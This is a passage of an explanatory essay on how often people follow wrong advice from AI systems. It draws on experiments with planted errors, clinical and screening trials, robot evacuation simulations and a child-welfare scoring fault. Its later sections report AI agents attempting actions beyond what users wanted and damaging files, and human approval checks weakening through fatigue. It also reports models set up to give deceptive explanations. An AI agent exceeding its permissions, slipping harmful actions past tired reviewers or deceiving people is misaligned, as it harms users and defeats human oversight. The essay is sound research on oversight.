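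People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the pictures on which it misled the others, so almost all of the mistakes in the other groups came from the AI's advice. People may follow wrong advice even when they have noticed that the AI makes errors, because knowing roughly how often it errs doesn't tell them which answers to reject. In Experiment 1, students who had read no error rate estimated it at 22% on average, close to the actual 17%, yet they followed more of the wrong advice than either of the other groups.

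These results may not extend to very reliable systems. A truthful notice about an AI with a 2% error rate would have to read "2% wrong" or "98% correct", and either could reassure people more than it warned them.

### Rare errors and many participants

Researchers can study rare errors by recruiting more people and giving each of them a single error. For simple tasks, this need not cost much. In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute paid participants £1.30 to classify 85 pictures, which took about 13 minutes. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups requires nearly 400 people in each. At Vicente and Matute's rate, they would cost about £1,000 in total before platform fees, but recruiting as many radiologists would be far more difficult.

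Here too, researchers should choose at random which item has the error, so that hard items don't distort the result. The design's main drawback is that researchers learn very little about an individual from a single decision. They could estimate how often people defer on average, but not whether a few people account for most of the deference.

Researchers could test whether the error rate changes deference by giving every group the same test error at the same point, say on item 40, and varying how often the AI was wrong before it. Jones and colleagues similarly varied the first four conversations and compared responses in the fifth. With this design, each participant contributes only one decision to the comparison, so planting more errors no longer reduces the number of participants needed.

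Very low error rates would still be impractical to test. The lung-clot software misses a clot in about one of every 500 scans it clears, so for 385 people to see one miss each, they would have to read more than 190,000 cleared scans in total. Researchers could instead test several higher rates and extrapolate. Caruso and colleagues offer some support for extrapolating, because the shift in people's willingness to report a target grew roughly in line with the difference in how common targets were. But most of the low target rates in their data were between 2 and 5%, with few below 1%, and the studies concerned rare targets rather than rare AI mistakes.

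## Artificial tasks, staged danger and expert participants

Vicente and Matute could recruit hundreds of people cheaply because anyone can judge whether a picture contains more dark cells than light ones. But few people do anything like this at work, so critics often call the results of such tasks artificial.

The complaint that these experiments are artificial is easier to assess if "artificial" means that they remove the conditions of ordinary work. People who use AI at work can usually check other sources, ask colleagues, return to a case later and draw on months of experience with the tool. They are also responsible for the result. Most experiments remove nearly all of these conditions.

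Some of these losses probably raise deference rates. A participant who can't look anything up has to choose between the AI's answer and her own knowledge. If she can't return to a case, her first decision counts as final. In practice, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis on Monday may drop it on Thursday when a blood test comes back.

The other losses could raise or lower measured deference. Skitka's students made as many errors in pairs as alone, but a colleague who had used a tool for a year would presumably help more than a fellow student. With long experience, people may learn where a tool fails, or they may stop checking for failures. Responsibility can make people more or less willing to overrule an AI, depending on which mistakes bring the most blame.

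### Looking real and thinking the same way

A task can look like real work without requiring the same thinking. A radiologist in an experiment may read real mammograms on a proper screen, but she will search differently if she suspects that the researchers have included far more cancers than she would see in a normal week. The student participants in Skitka's experiment used a joystick and four gauges that looked little like a cockpit, but they had to steer and monitor at the same time, as pilots do.

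Researchers who study AI explanations often use a simplified task, in which participants read an explanation and predict what the AI will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this with a task in which people made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the simplified task did not predict results on the decision-making task. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted or liked a system didn't predict how well they performed with it either.

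Both tasks involve an AI and its explanation, but a person who is predicting the AI's answer succeeds by matching it even when it is wrong, so she can't over-rely on it. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because participants make a decision instead. The finding still shows that a convenient task may not give the same results as the one it replaces.

Researchers have also mostly used participants who are easy to recruit. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them the participants were novices, usually members of the public or online workers. In 45% of the 22, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. About half of the papers listed laypeople or unsuitable tasks as a limitation. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI.

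These counts cover only experiments that used particular measures of reliance, and medical researchers often recruit doctors. But much of the general evidence about deference comes from people doing a task for the first time. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied more on AI advice, especially as the task became more complex. If that is typical, deference rates measured in novices will overstate how often professionals defer in their own jobs.

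### Trained doctors and written cases

The trial with 44 physicians that Sánchez described is a good test of whether professionals do better. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions.

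All the doctors could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use conventional medical resources. Half of them got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the scoring. Doctors earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, choosing the most likely diagnosis and proposing next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

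| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both groups diagnosed the same six patients, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result, though they might in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Professional knowledge, training in AI and access to other sources did not prevent the loss.

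The loss on the flawed cases may be larger than the 14-point difference in the table. If the scores are averages over all six cases, and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference comes from the three flawed cases, where the loss would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the doctors who didn't consult it lost nothing, those who did would have lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

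None of these figures is a deference rate. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers had no baseline without AI, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A doctor could also lose points by overlooking a finding without adopting ChatGPT's diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, which is plausible, but these scores can't establish it.

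The trial also does not show that the 20-hour course was useless. Every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done with the same advice.

In 2026 the same team ran a trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, in which warning signals raised scores by 7.6 points. This suggests that doctors can benefit from being told to be careful. Hospitals may not be able to fully copy the method, because researchers who plant errors know which recommendations need a warning, while a working system would have to predict its own mistakes.

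Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor does. Whoever writes the description has already decided which facts are relevant and recorded them accurately. The doctor can't examine the patient, ask another question or notice that he looks sicker than his test results suggest. In the trial she could earn points for proposing a sensible next test, but she never received a result that could show her diagnosis was wrong. With a real patient, that result might lead her to correct a wrong first diagnosis, though some patients would be harmed before it arrived and some errors would never be discovered.

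Some of what a written case leaves out would make the doctor's job harder. On a ward she may have much less than twelve minutes for each patient, and nobody will have organised the relevant facts into a few paragraphs. A written case gives her unusually good conditions for spotting a mistake in the AI's reasoning, yet the doctors in Qazi's study still missed a good deal.

### Errors people write and errors models make

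The errors in that trial were deliberate, and researchers can use a language model to make such errors very persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 statements, which were either news headlines or trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their answer. Some participants also saw an explanation with the verdict.

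False explanations changed beliefs more than wrong verdicts given without an explanation, and were more convincing than honest explanations. A tendency to think analytically did not reliably protect people. But participants found an explanation less credible when its conclusion didn't follow from its reasons, so a careful reader can catch some errors from the argument alone.

The only purpose of these explanations was to make a falsehood look true. A model that makes an ordinary mistake isn't arguing for an assigned position and may hedge or contradict itself, though it may also sound just as fluent. The study is good evidence about AI set up to mislead people, but it may overstate how persuasive accidental errors are.

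One advantage of accidental errors is that they tend to fall on cases that people also find difficult. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested seven models on the admission records of 158 real patients with rare blood diseases. The best model included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases. The researchers also scored the diagnosis a doctor had made at each patient's admission. The better the doctor's diagnosis, the more likely the models were to list the right disease (a correlation of 0.57) and the higher they tended to rank it (0.65).

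Planted errors that fall on easy cases are probably easier to catch than a model's own errors, so an experiment that uses them could underestimate deference even if the errors are well written.

In the second part of the study, 28 doctors each diagnosed five of the patients. They gave a first diagnosis, saw ChatGPT-o1's ten suggestions, answered again, and then read the model's reasoning before giving a final answer. They could not go back to earlier pages. The suggestions significantly improved the accuracy of the less experienced doctors, but not of the specialists. When the right disease was missing from the list, doctors often failed to improve and sometimes did worse.

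Failing to improve isn't deference, because a doctor who started with the wrong diagnosis and received a list without the right one may have had no help in finding it. Harm is clear only when a doctor gave up a right diagnosis. Even then, a list of ten leaves her to choose among the alternatives, so it puts less pressure on her than a single confident recommendation.

The finding for specialists fits earlier results in which experienced readers followed wrong advice less than novices did. It also shows a possible drawback of experience, since people who seldom change their minds will miss some good suggestions. But each of the four experience levels had only seven doctors, who together made 35 diagnoses. If the model left the right disease off its list about 30% of the time, as in the first part of the study, the doctors at each level saw only about ten faulty lists, too few to tell whether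 specialists resisted them better.

Expertise in a task is also different from experience with a tool. A consultant who has treated blood diseases for 20 years may be using a particular language model for the first time. Studies that compare junior and senior doctors measure expertise in the task, but neither group has had time to learn how the model tends to behave.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. AMIE could answer follow-up questions, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

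The cardiologists reported no hallucinations (statements the AI had made up) in 91.6% of the cases where they used AMIE. In 6.5%, they reported one that was probably clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that did not appear in the imaging report. When the cardiologist asked about it directly, AMIE withdrew the claim.

The figures can't show whether the cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, because they come from the cardiologists' own reports, which would leave out any hallucination a cardiologist missed. To measure the share they caught, researchers would need independent experts to find every error in AMIE's output and then check which ones remained in the cardiologists' assessments.

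The trial does show that AMIE's help was useful to the cardiologists overall. Specialists in inherited heart disease, who didn't know which assessments had involved AMIE, found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments (14 patients) and 24.3% of the unassisted ones (26 patients). Some of the errors in the assisted assessments may have come from AMIE.

AMIE backed down when questioned, which also points to a difference between real and planted errors. A user who doubts a real system's answer can sometimes get a correction just by asking. Jones and colleagues instructed their model to keep arguing for a false answer, and fixed text can't respond to a challenge at all. Asking protects only users who are already suspicious, and a model that gives way too easily may also abandon a right answer.

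### Following a robot in a mock fire

None of these doctors could harm a patient by being wrong, because the cases were either fictitious or in the past. Some researchers have tried to make mistakes feel more serious by staging an emergency.

The best-known attempt is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016). Most of the volunteers (42 people, according to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*) were college students. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led them to a conference room, and for some of them it made obvious mistakes on the way. Once they were inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the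 doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

In Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), Robinette explains that everyone followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. He had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved unreliable. Only mistakes during the emergency made people less willing to follow it, and even then some went where it pointed, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

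The researchers thought that people saw the robot as an authority and were more likely to trust it under stress. CBS News reports that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, which fits that explanation. But the researchers also offered other explanations, listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

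Following the robot may also have been fairly sensible. The hallway the volunteers came through was full of smoke, and a robot described as an emergency guide was pointing another way. Someone who didn't know the building could reasonably have guessed that the back exit was safer. Having seen the robot make a mistake earlier was a reason to doubt it, but a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting might still guide people correctly to a fire exit. Walking towards a blocked, dark room is harder to defend, and fewer people did it.

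### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, raised the stakes differently by telling participants they were controlling an armed drone and reminding them that a mistake could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had shown.

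Participants answered and rated their confidence, and then a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but not that its advice was random. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen.

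However, participants were not equally likely to change right and wrong answers. If they had been, their accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen to about 46%. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, the published figures imply the following.

| First answer | Kept when the robot disagreed | Changed when the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 53% |
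| Wrong | 28% | 72% |

In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, these results are a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 47% and a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 72%. Participants also changed their answers more often when they were less confident. They apparently had some sense of which memories to trust, but not enough to offset the harm from random advice.

Their behaviour looks even better by the knowledge standard. Their average confidence before the robot spoke was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who is barely sure what she saw has good reason to listen to a robot that says it was built to process images, even if it admits it can be wrong. People who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more, so belief in its competence seems to explain at least part of their deference.

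Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not intend to model how the military identifies targets. Military staff would normally see an image for more than a fraction of a second and could consult other sources and other people. The experiment tests whether grave language makes people hold on to an uncertain memory when a robot disagrees, and often it seems not to. The results are little help in estimating how often a trained officer would accept a wrong target from a system she knew.

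### Virtual reality

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) used simulation in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* because staging fires in real buildings is difficult and expensive. In a University of California, Merced, study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* and reported in December 2026, about 300 students went through a virtual fire or shooting. Hong Yeon-ju (2026) describes the study's set-up in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the Korean news site Insight.

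The simulation began in a copy of the real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on the desk. In the simulated fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt warm air from a heater. In the simulated shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. A robot guide had already lost its way twice and reported this to participants. When the emergency began, it told them to follow it.

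When a robot directed participants towards the flames or gunfire, 59% followed, passing a safe exit or hiding place on the way. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a less human-looking one. When the robot shut down instead of giving directions, every participant fled or hid.

That comparison rules out the possibility that people would have walked towards the danger anyway. The researchers also seem to have taken seriously the objection that participants follow robots because they think the experiment requires it. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the simulation. In it, the robot told participants they could go anywhere, gave them two minutes to explore, and later said they could leave by any exit they saw. Participants also practised leading the robot out of a building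 by a route of their choice.

These steps make it unlikely that most participants thought they had no choice, but they may still have had no reason to leave. A participant may go along with the robot because it is the most interesting thing in the simulation, or because she wants to see what happens.

### When nobody can be hurt

The "mortal danger" in the Turlock Journal headline *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* existed only in the simulation. In the version Holbrook and colleagues described in 2023, participants sat in a swivel chair and slid their feet to walk in the simulation. They presumably knew that no fire or bullet could reach them.

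The researchers have some evidence that people took the situations seriously. In the virtual emergencies, everyone escaped or hid when the robot shut down. In the drone task, people who first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who first identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance even to simulate killing.

But participants who were only playing along would behave in much the same way. Someone acting out a fire runs for the exit if she is alone and follows the guide if there is one. Someone acting as a responsible drone operator is careful about civilians. The evidence shows that participants understood the scene and cared about behaving appropriately in it, but not that they believed the danger was real. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that behaviour in virtual reality resembles behaviour in earlier emergencies with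 real robots, but those emergencies were also staged.

The mock fire is stronger evidence than a virtual-reality test in one respect. The alarm came without warning in a real building, so at least some volunteers may have believed it, whereas people wearing a headset know that what they see isn't real.

Real fear could change the rates in either direction. The Merced researchers think that extreme stress narrows attention and makes people look for someone to rely on. If so, people in a real fire would follow a robot more often. But frightened people might instead ignore the robot and run for the door they came in by. The 20-point gap between the two virtual robots is probably more informative than the overall rate of 59%, because people who were just acting out the story would have had less reason to treat the robots differently. Still, the gap could partly reflect the humanoid's greater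 appeal as a character.

Researchers can't put people in real danger, but they can make a wrong choice unpleasant. In 2023 Holbrook and colleagues were adding a full-body suit that stimulates nerves and muscles electrically, so that a simulated injury causes real pain. If people kept following a faulty robot even when doing so hurt, curiosity and politeness would become much weaker explanations. The suit would help only when the danger is to the participants themselves. In the drone task, the people at risk are imaginary, and participants know this when they decide whether to fire.

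## Whether laboratory rates hold in real deployments

People usually quote a deference rate to support a conclusion about some workplace. Written out, the inference is:

1. In the experiment, participants followed *x*% of the planted errors.
2. The deployment resembles the experiment in everything that affects how often people follow wrong advice.
3. So people in the deployment will follow about *x*% of the wrong advice they receive.

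The rate at which people follow wrong advice in a laboratory is weak evidence of the rate in a workplace. Both rates depend on how well people know the task, how easily they can check the answer, how often the AI errs and how serious a mistake would be for them. No experiment matches a workplace in all of these respects, and each mismatch adds uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory rate is 50%, and the workplace differs in two ways, each of which might double or halve the odds that a person follows wrong advice. The workplace rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

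Weaker conclusions need less resemblance.

| Conclusion about the workplace | What has to carry over from the experiment |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice leads some people into mistakes they would not have made alone | At least part of whatever caused the deference |
| One way of presenting advice leads to less deference than another | The direction of the difference |
| People follow *x*% of the wrong advice | Everything that affects the rate, or a known correction for each difference |

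An experiment with a no-AI baseline can provide considerable evidence that deference occurs. Inexperienced readers called far fewer healthy brain scans unremarkable when an AI had marked an aneurysm on them. The conclusion that deference occurs would fail in a hospital only if conditions there eliminated this effect entirely.

Comparisons between designs are a little riskier to apply to real deployments. Buçinca and colleagues reduced deference from 64% to 48% by making people decide before seeing the advice, request it or wait for it. A hospital could hope for some reduction without expecting the full 16 points. But the benefit could vanish if radiologists who have to enter a first opinion on 200 images a day start entering one without thinking, just to reach the next screen.

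Researchers can test a predicted rate only in a workplace where somebody knows which advice was wrong. Such workplaces are rare, but software faults occasionally make the test possible.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each referral from 1 to 20. The score reflected the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the referral a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

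The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real information, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores, most of them close to the correct ones. The researchers worked out the correct score for each of 11,802 referrals and compared it with what the workers did.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
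| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

The workers did take the tool into account. Among referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they often noticed when a score was too low, and they seem to have picked the right families to investigate. When they investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, social workers provided services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15% for other referrals with the same displayed scores.

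The 57% includes families the workers would have investigated without any label, so it is not a deference rate. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated about 45% of all referrals and 58% of those with the highest correct scores. The baseline for the wrongly labelled referrals is probably between these two rates, since most of the errors were small. The formula for estimating deference from a no-AI baseline gives 22% if the baseline is 45%, and no deference if it is 58%.

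The fault also differed from a planted error in ways that probably made it easier to catch. It corrupted the tool's inputs, but the workers could still see the correct records and had heard the call themselves. If a model misjudged a family from correct records, workers would find no mismatch between its inputs and the records. These workers had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

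No one knew the right answer for each family, either. A planted error contradicts a known fact, but a score here counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced. A worker who investigated a family with a wrongly high score may therefore have been right to do so. Wrong scores were also not randomly assigned to referrals, so the families who got them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

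Even with these limits, the study provides evidence that no experiment could, because the workers were making real decisions about children and didn't know that anyone would compare their choices with corrected scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised trial of the same question would be unethical. They also cite a study of judges in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh, a difference that a single deference rate would hide.

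### A trial in which AI helped

Results from breast screening seem to conflict. Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when a simulated AI was wrong. But in Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), radiologists found more cancers with a real AI than without one.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

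| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists' workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not substantially worse on this measure.

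Both findings can be true because the trial measured the net effect of advice that was mostly right, while the experiment measured what happened when the advice was wrong. Suppose radiologists would find 740 of 1,000 cancers on their own. An AI correctly flags 900 of the 1,000, and the radiologists find 87% of those, or 783. The AI misses the other 100, and the radiologists are so reassured by the lack of a flag that they find only 30 of them instead of 74. In total they find 813 cancers, 73 more than without the AI, even though its mistakes lead them to miss 44 they would otherwise have found.

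If radiologists' responses to good and bad advice stayed the same, the AI would do more harm than good once it missed more than about 23% of the cancers. In the last 40 cases of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A tool could therefore look harmful in a laboratory and be useful in a clinic even if radiologists responded to its errors the same way in both settings.

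Radiologists in the Swedish study may not have responded as laboratory participants did, because the researchers arranged the work differently. The software showed the risk score from the start but hid its marks on the image until the radiologist had nearly finished reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted the score to influence radiologists, and expected them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

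The trial's interim results include something close to a deference rate for false alarms. The AI flagged 490 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, so they recalled only 53 (15%) of the 354 women in whom nobody found a cancer. These radiologists were clearly willing to overrule the software, but the 15% is only roughly comparable to a laboratory rate, because a high risk score doesn't assert that a woman has cancer, and some of those not recalled may have had one.

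Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI did not seem to introduce harmful automation bias. But the overall rate can't rule that bias out, since radiologists could have recalled more healthy women with high scores and fewer with low ones. It also doesn't count cancers that radiologists overlooked because of a low score. In earlier studies, 20 to 30% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If that was also true of the 82 such cancers in the AI group, radiologists missed about 16 to 25 visible cancers, though they would have missed some of those without AI too.

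The benefit also depends on what the AI replaces. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI found about as many cancers as before, while a Korean study in which a single radiologist worked with AI found 13.8% more. The review gives a pooled average but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that routine screening of 463,094 women in Germany had detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

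Radiologists' behaviour may also change after a successful trial. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead people to rely on AI too much, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. Unaided skill may change too. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study had no control group, so the decline may have another cause. But if unaided skill does fall, a deference rate measured when a tool is new will become less accurate over time.

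### What logs and incident reports leave out

Many systems record whether users accept or reject the AI's advice but not which advice was wrong, so their logs alone can't show how often users defer to faulty advice. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. About 88% of its alerts were false. If doctors had dismissed 88% of the alerts, the log would look the same whether they had dismissed exactly the false ones or had dismissed alerts at random and followed 12% of the false ones.

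AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only giving advice, create similar records. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97% of these requests, and that most are probably for safe, routine commands. This rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous requests. If 1% of requests were dangerous, users could reach 97% by rejecting every dangerous one and approving 98% of the rest, or by approving every dangerous one and 97% of the rest.

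Some evidence points to inattention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. To measure this, researchers need commands they know to be dangerous. The blog Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results in support of replacing most manual approval with automatic checks, but fatigue would produce this kind of decline.

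*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to do more than the user wanted. Participants approved 40.3% of the excessive actions they saw under one permission system, 46.1% under another, and 66.8% when they had written their own rules for the agent. The last figure isn't directly comparable because those participants saw only the actions their rules referred to them. Even so, people approved between 40% and 86% of unwanted actions in two tests of a similar task, so predicting one result from the other would have given an answer wrong by a factor of up to two.

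Approval logs also miss much of the supervision that people do. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. According to The Decoder, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) variously set limits in advance, watched the agent work or reviewed the result afterwards. Someone who approves a bad command may still notice the mistake later and, if it is reversible, undo it.

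Incident reports record failures and leave out the errors that people caught, so they can't show how often people approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Those 105 failures would come from about 117 harmful actions if users approve 90% of the ones they see, or from 10,500 if they approve 1%. In 80 of the reports, users had switched off approval requests, so they never judged the harmful action.

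The same applies to court filings that cite cases a chatbot invented. A filing comes to public attention when a judge or opponent checks a citation that the lawyer failed to check. Invented cases leave no record if the lawyer found and deleted them, or if nobody noticed them. Negligence claims take even longer to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

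These records are good evidence that people do let AI errors through with serious results, and they can reveal why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some approval requests showed a command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves a request to run a setup script may not know what the script contains. To measure a rate, an organisation would have to check a random sample of the advice its staff accepted and rejected, and estimate how often they would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

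### Test images at airport security

Organisations can also insert known errors into everyday work. Airports have done something similar for years. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know in advance which X-rays have been altered. The software records whether she spots the added image and gives her feedback, which she would rarely get from real threats.

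Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined how well threat image projection works at a European airport, where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for the extra missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images of loose items in trays looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for images of bags.

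Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real threats, though perhaps not by much. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. But real attackers may hide weapons more cleverly than the software does, and this calculation doesn't account for that.

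Riz à Porta and colleagues think the rate at which screeners detect projected threats is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they detect. Screeners who do well on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Planted AI errors are likewise better for making comparisons than for estimating absolute rates.

Regular test images remind airport screeners what threats look like and give them a reason to stay alert, but screeners may also learn to look for signs that an image is fake instead of looking for weapons. Workers who see planted AI errors could similarly become good at recognising planted errors without getting better at catching the AI's own.

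The airport method also deliberately makes threats more common than they would otherwise be, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Any resulting increase in screeners' vigilance benefits the airport, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people behave without the tests.

### Planting errors in medicine

Threat image projection inserts a fake threat rather than wrong advice. A hospital that adapted it to study deference would have to give the radiologist wrong advice about either a current patient or an old case added to the radiologist's list.

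Planting wrong advice about a current patient would be very hard to justify. The patient, probably without having agreed to it, would bear a risk so that researchers could measure somebody else's behavior. A later check would reduce the danger without removing it. If radiologists followed 40 of 100 planted errors and the check caught 95% of the resulting mistakes, two patients would still go home with a wrong result. The AI's natural errors already expose patients to this danger, which is a good reason for a hospital to measure how often they get through, but not to add more errors when safer methods exist.

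A hospital could measure deference during routine work by planting faulty AI advice on an old case, so that no patient's treatment depends on the answer. It could take a mammogram with a cancer that doctors have since confirmed, add it to the day's list under an invented name, and pair it with an AI result that reports nothing suspicious. After the radiologist responded, the software would reveal the test and delete the case. Evans and colleagues slipped known cases into ordinary screening in much the same way for their study of rare cancers, though without AI advice.

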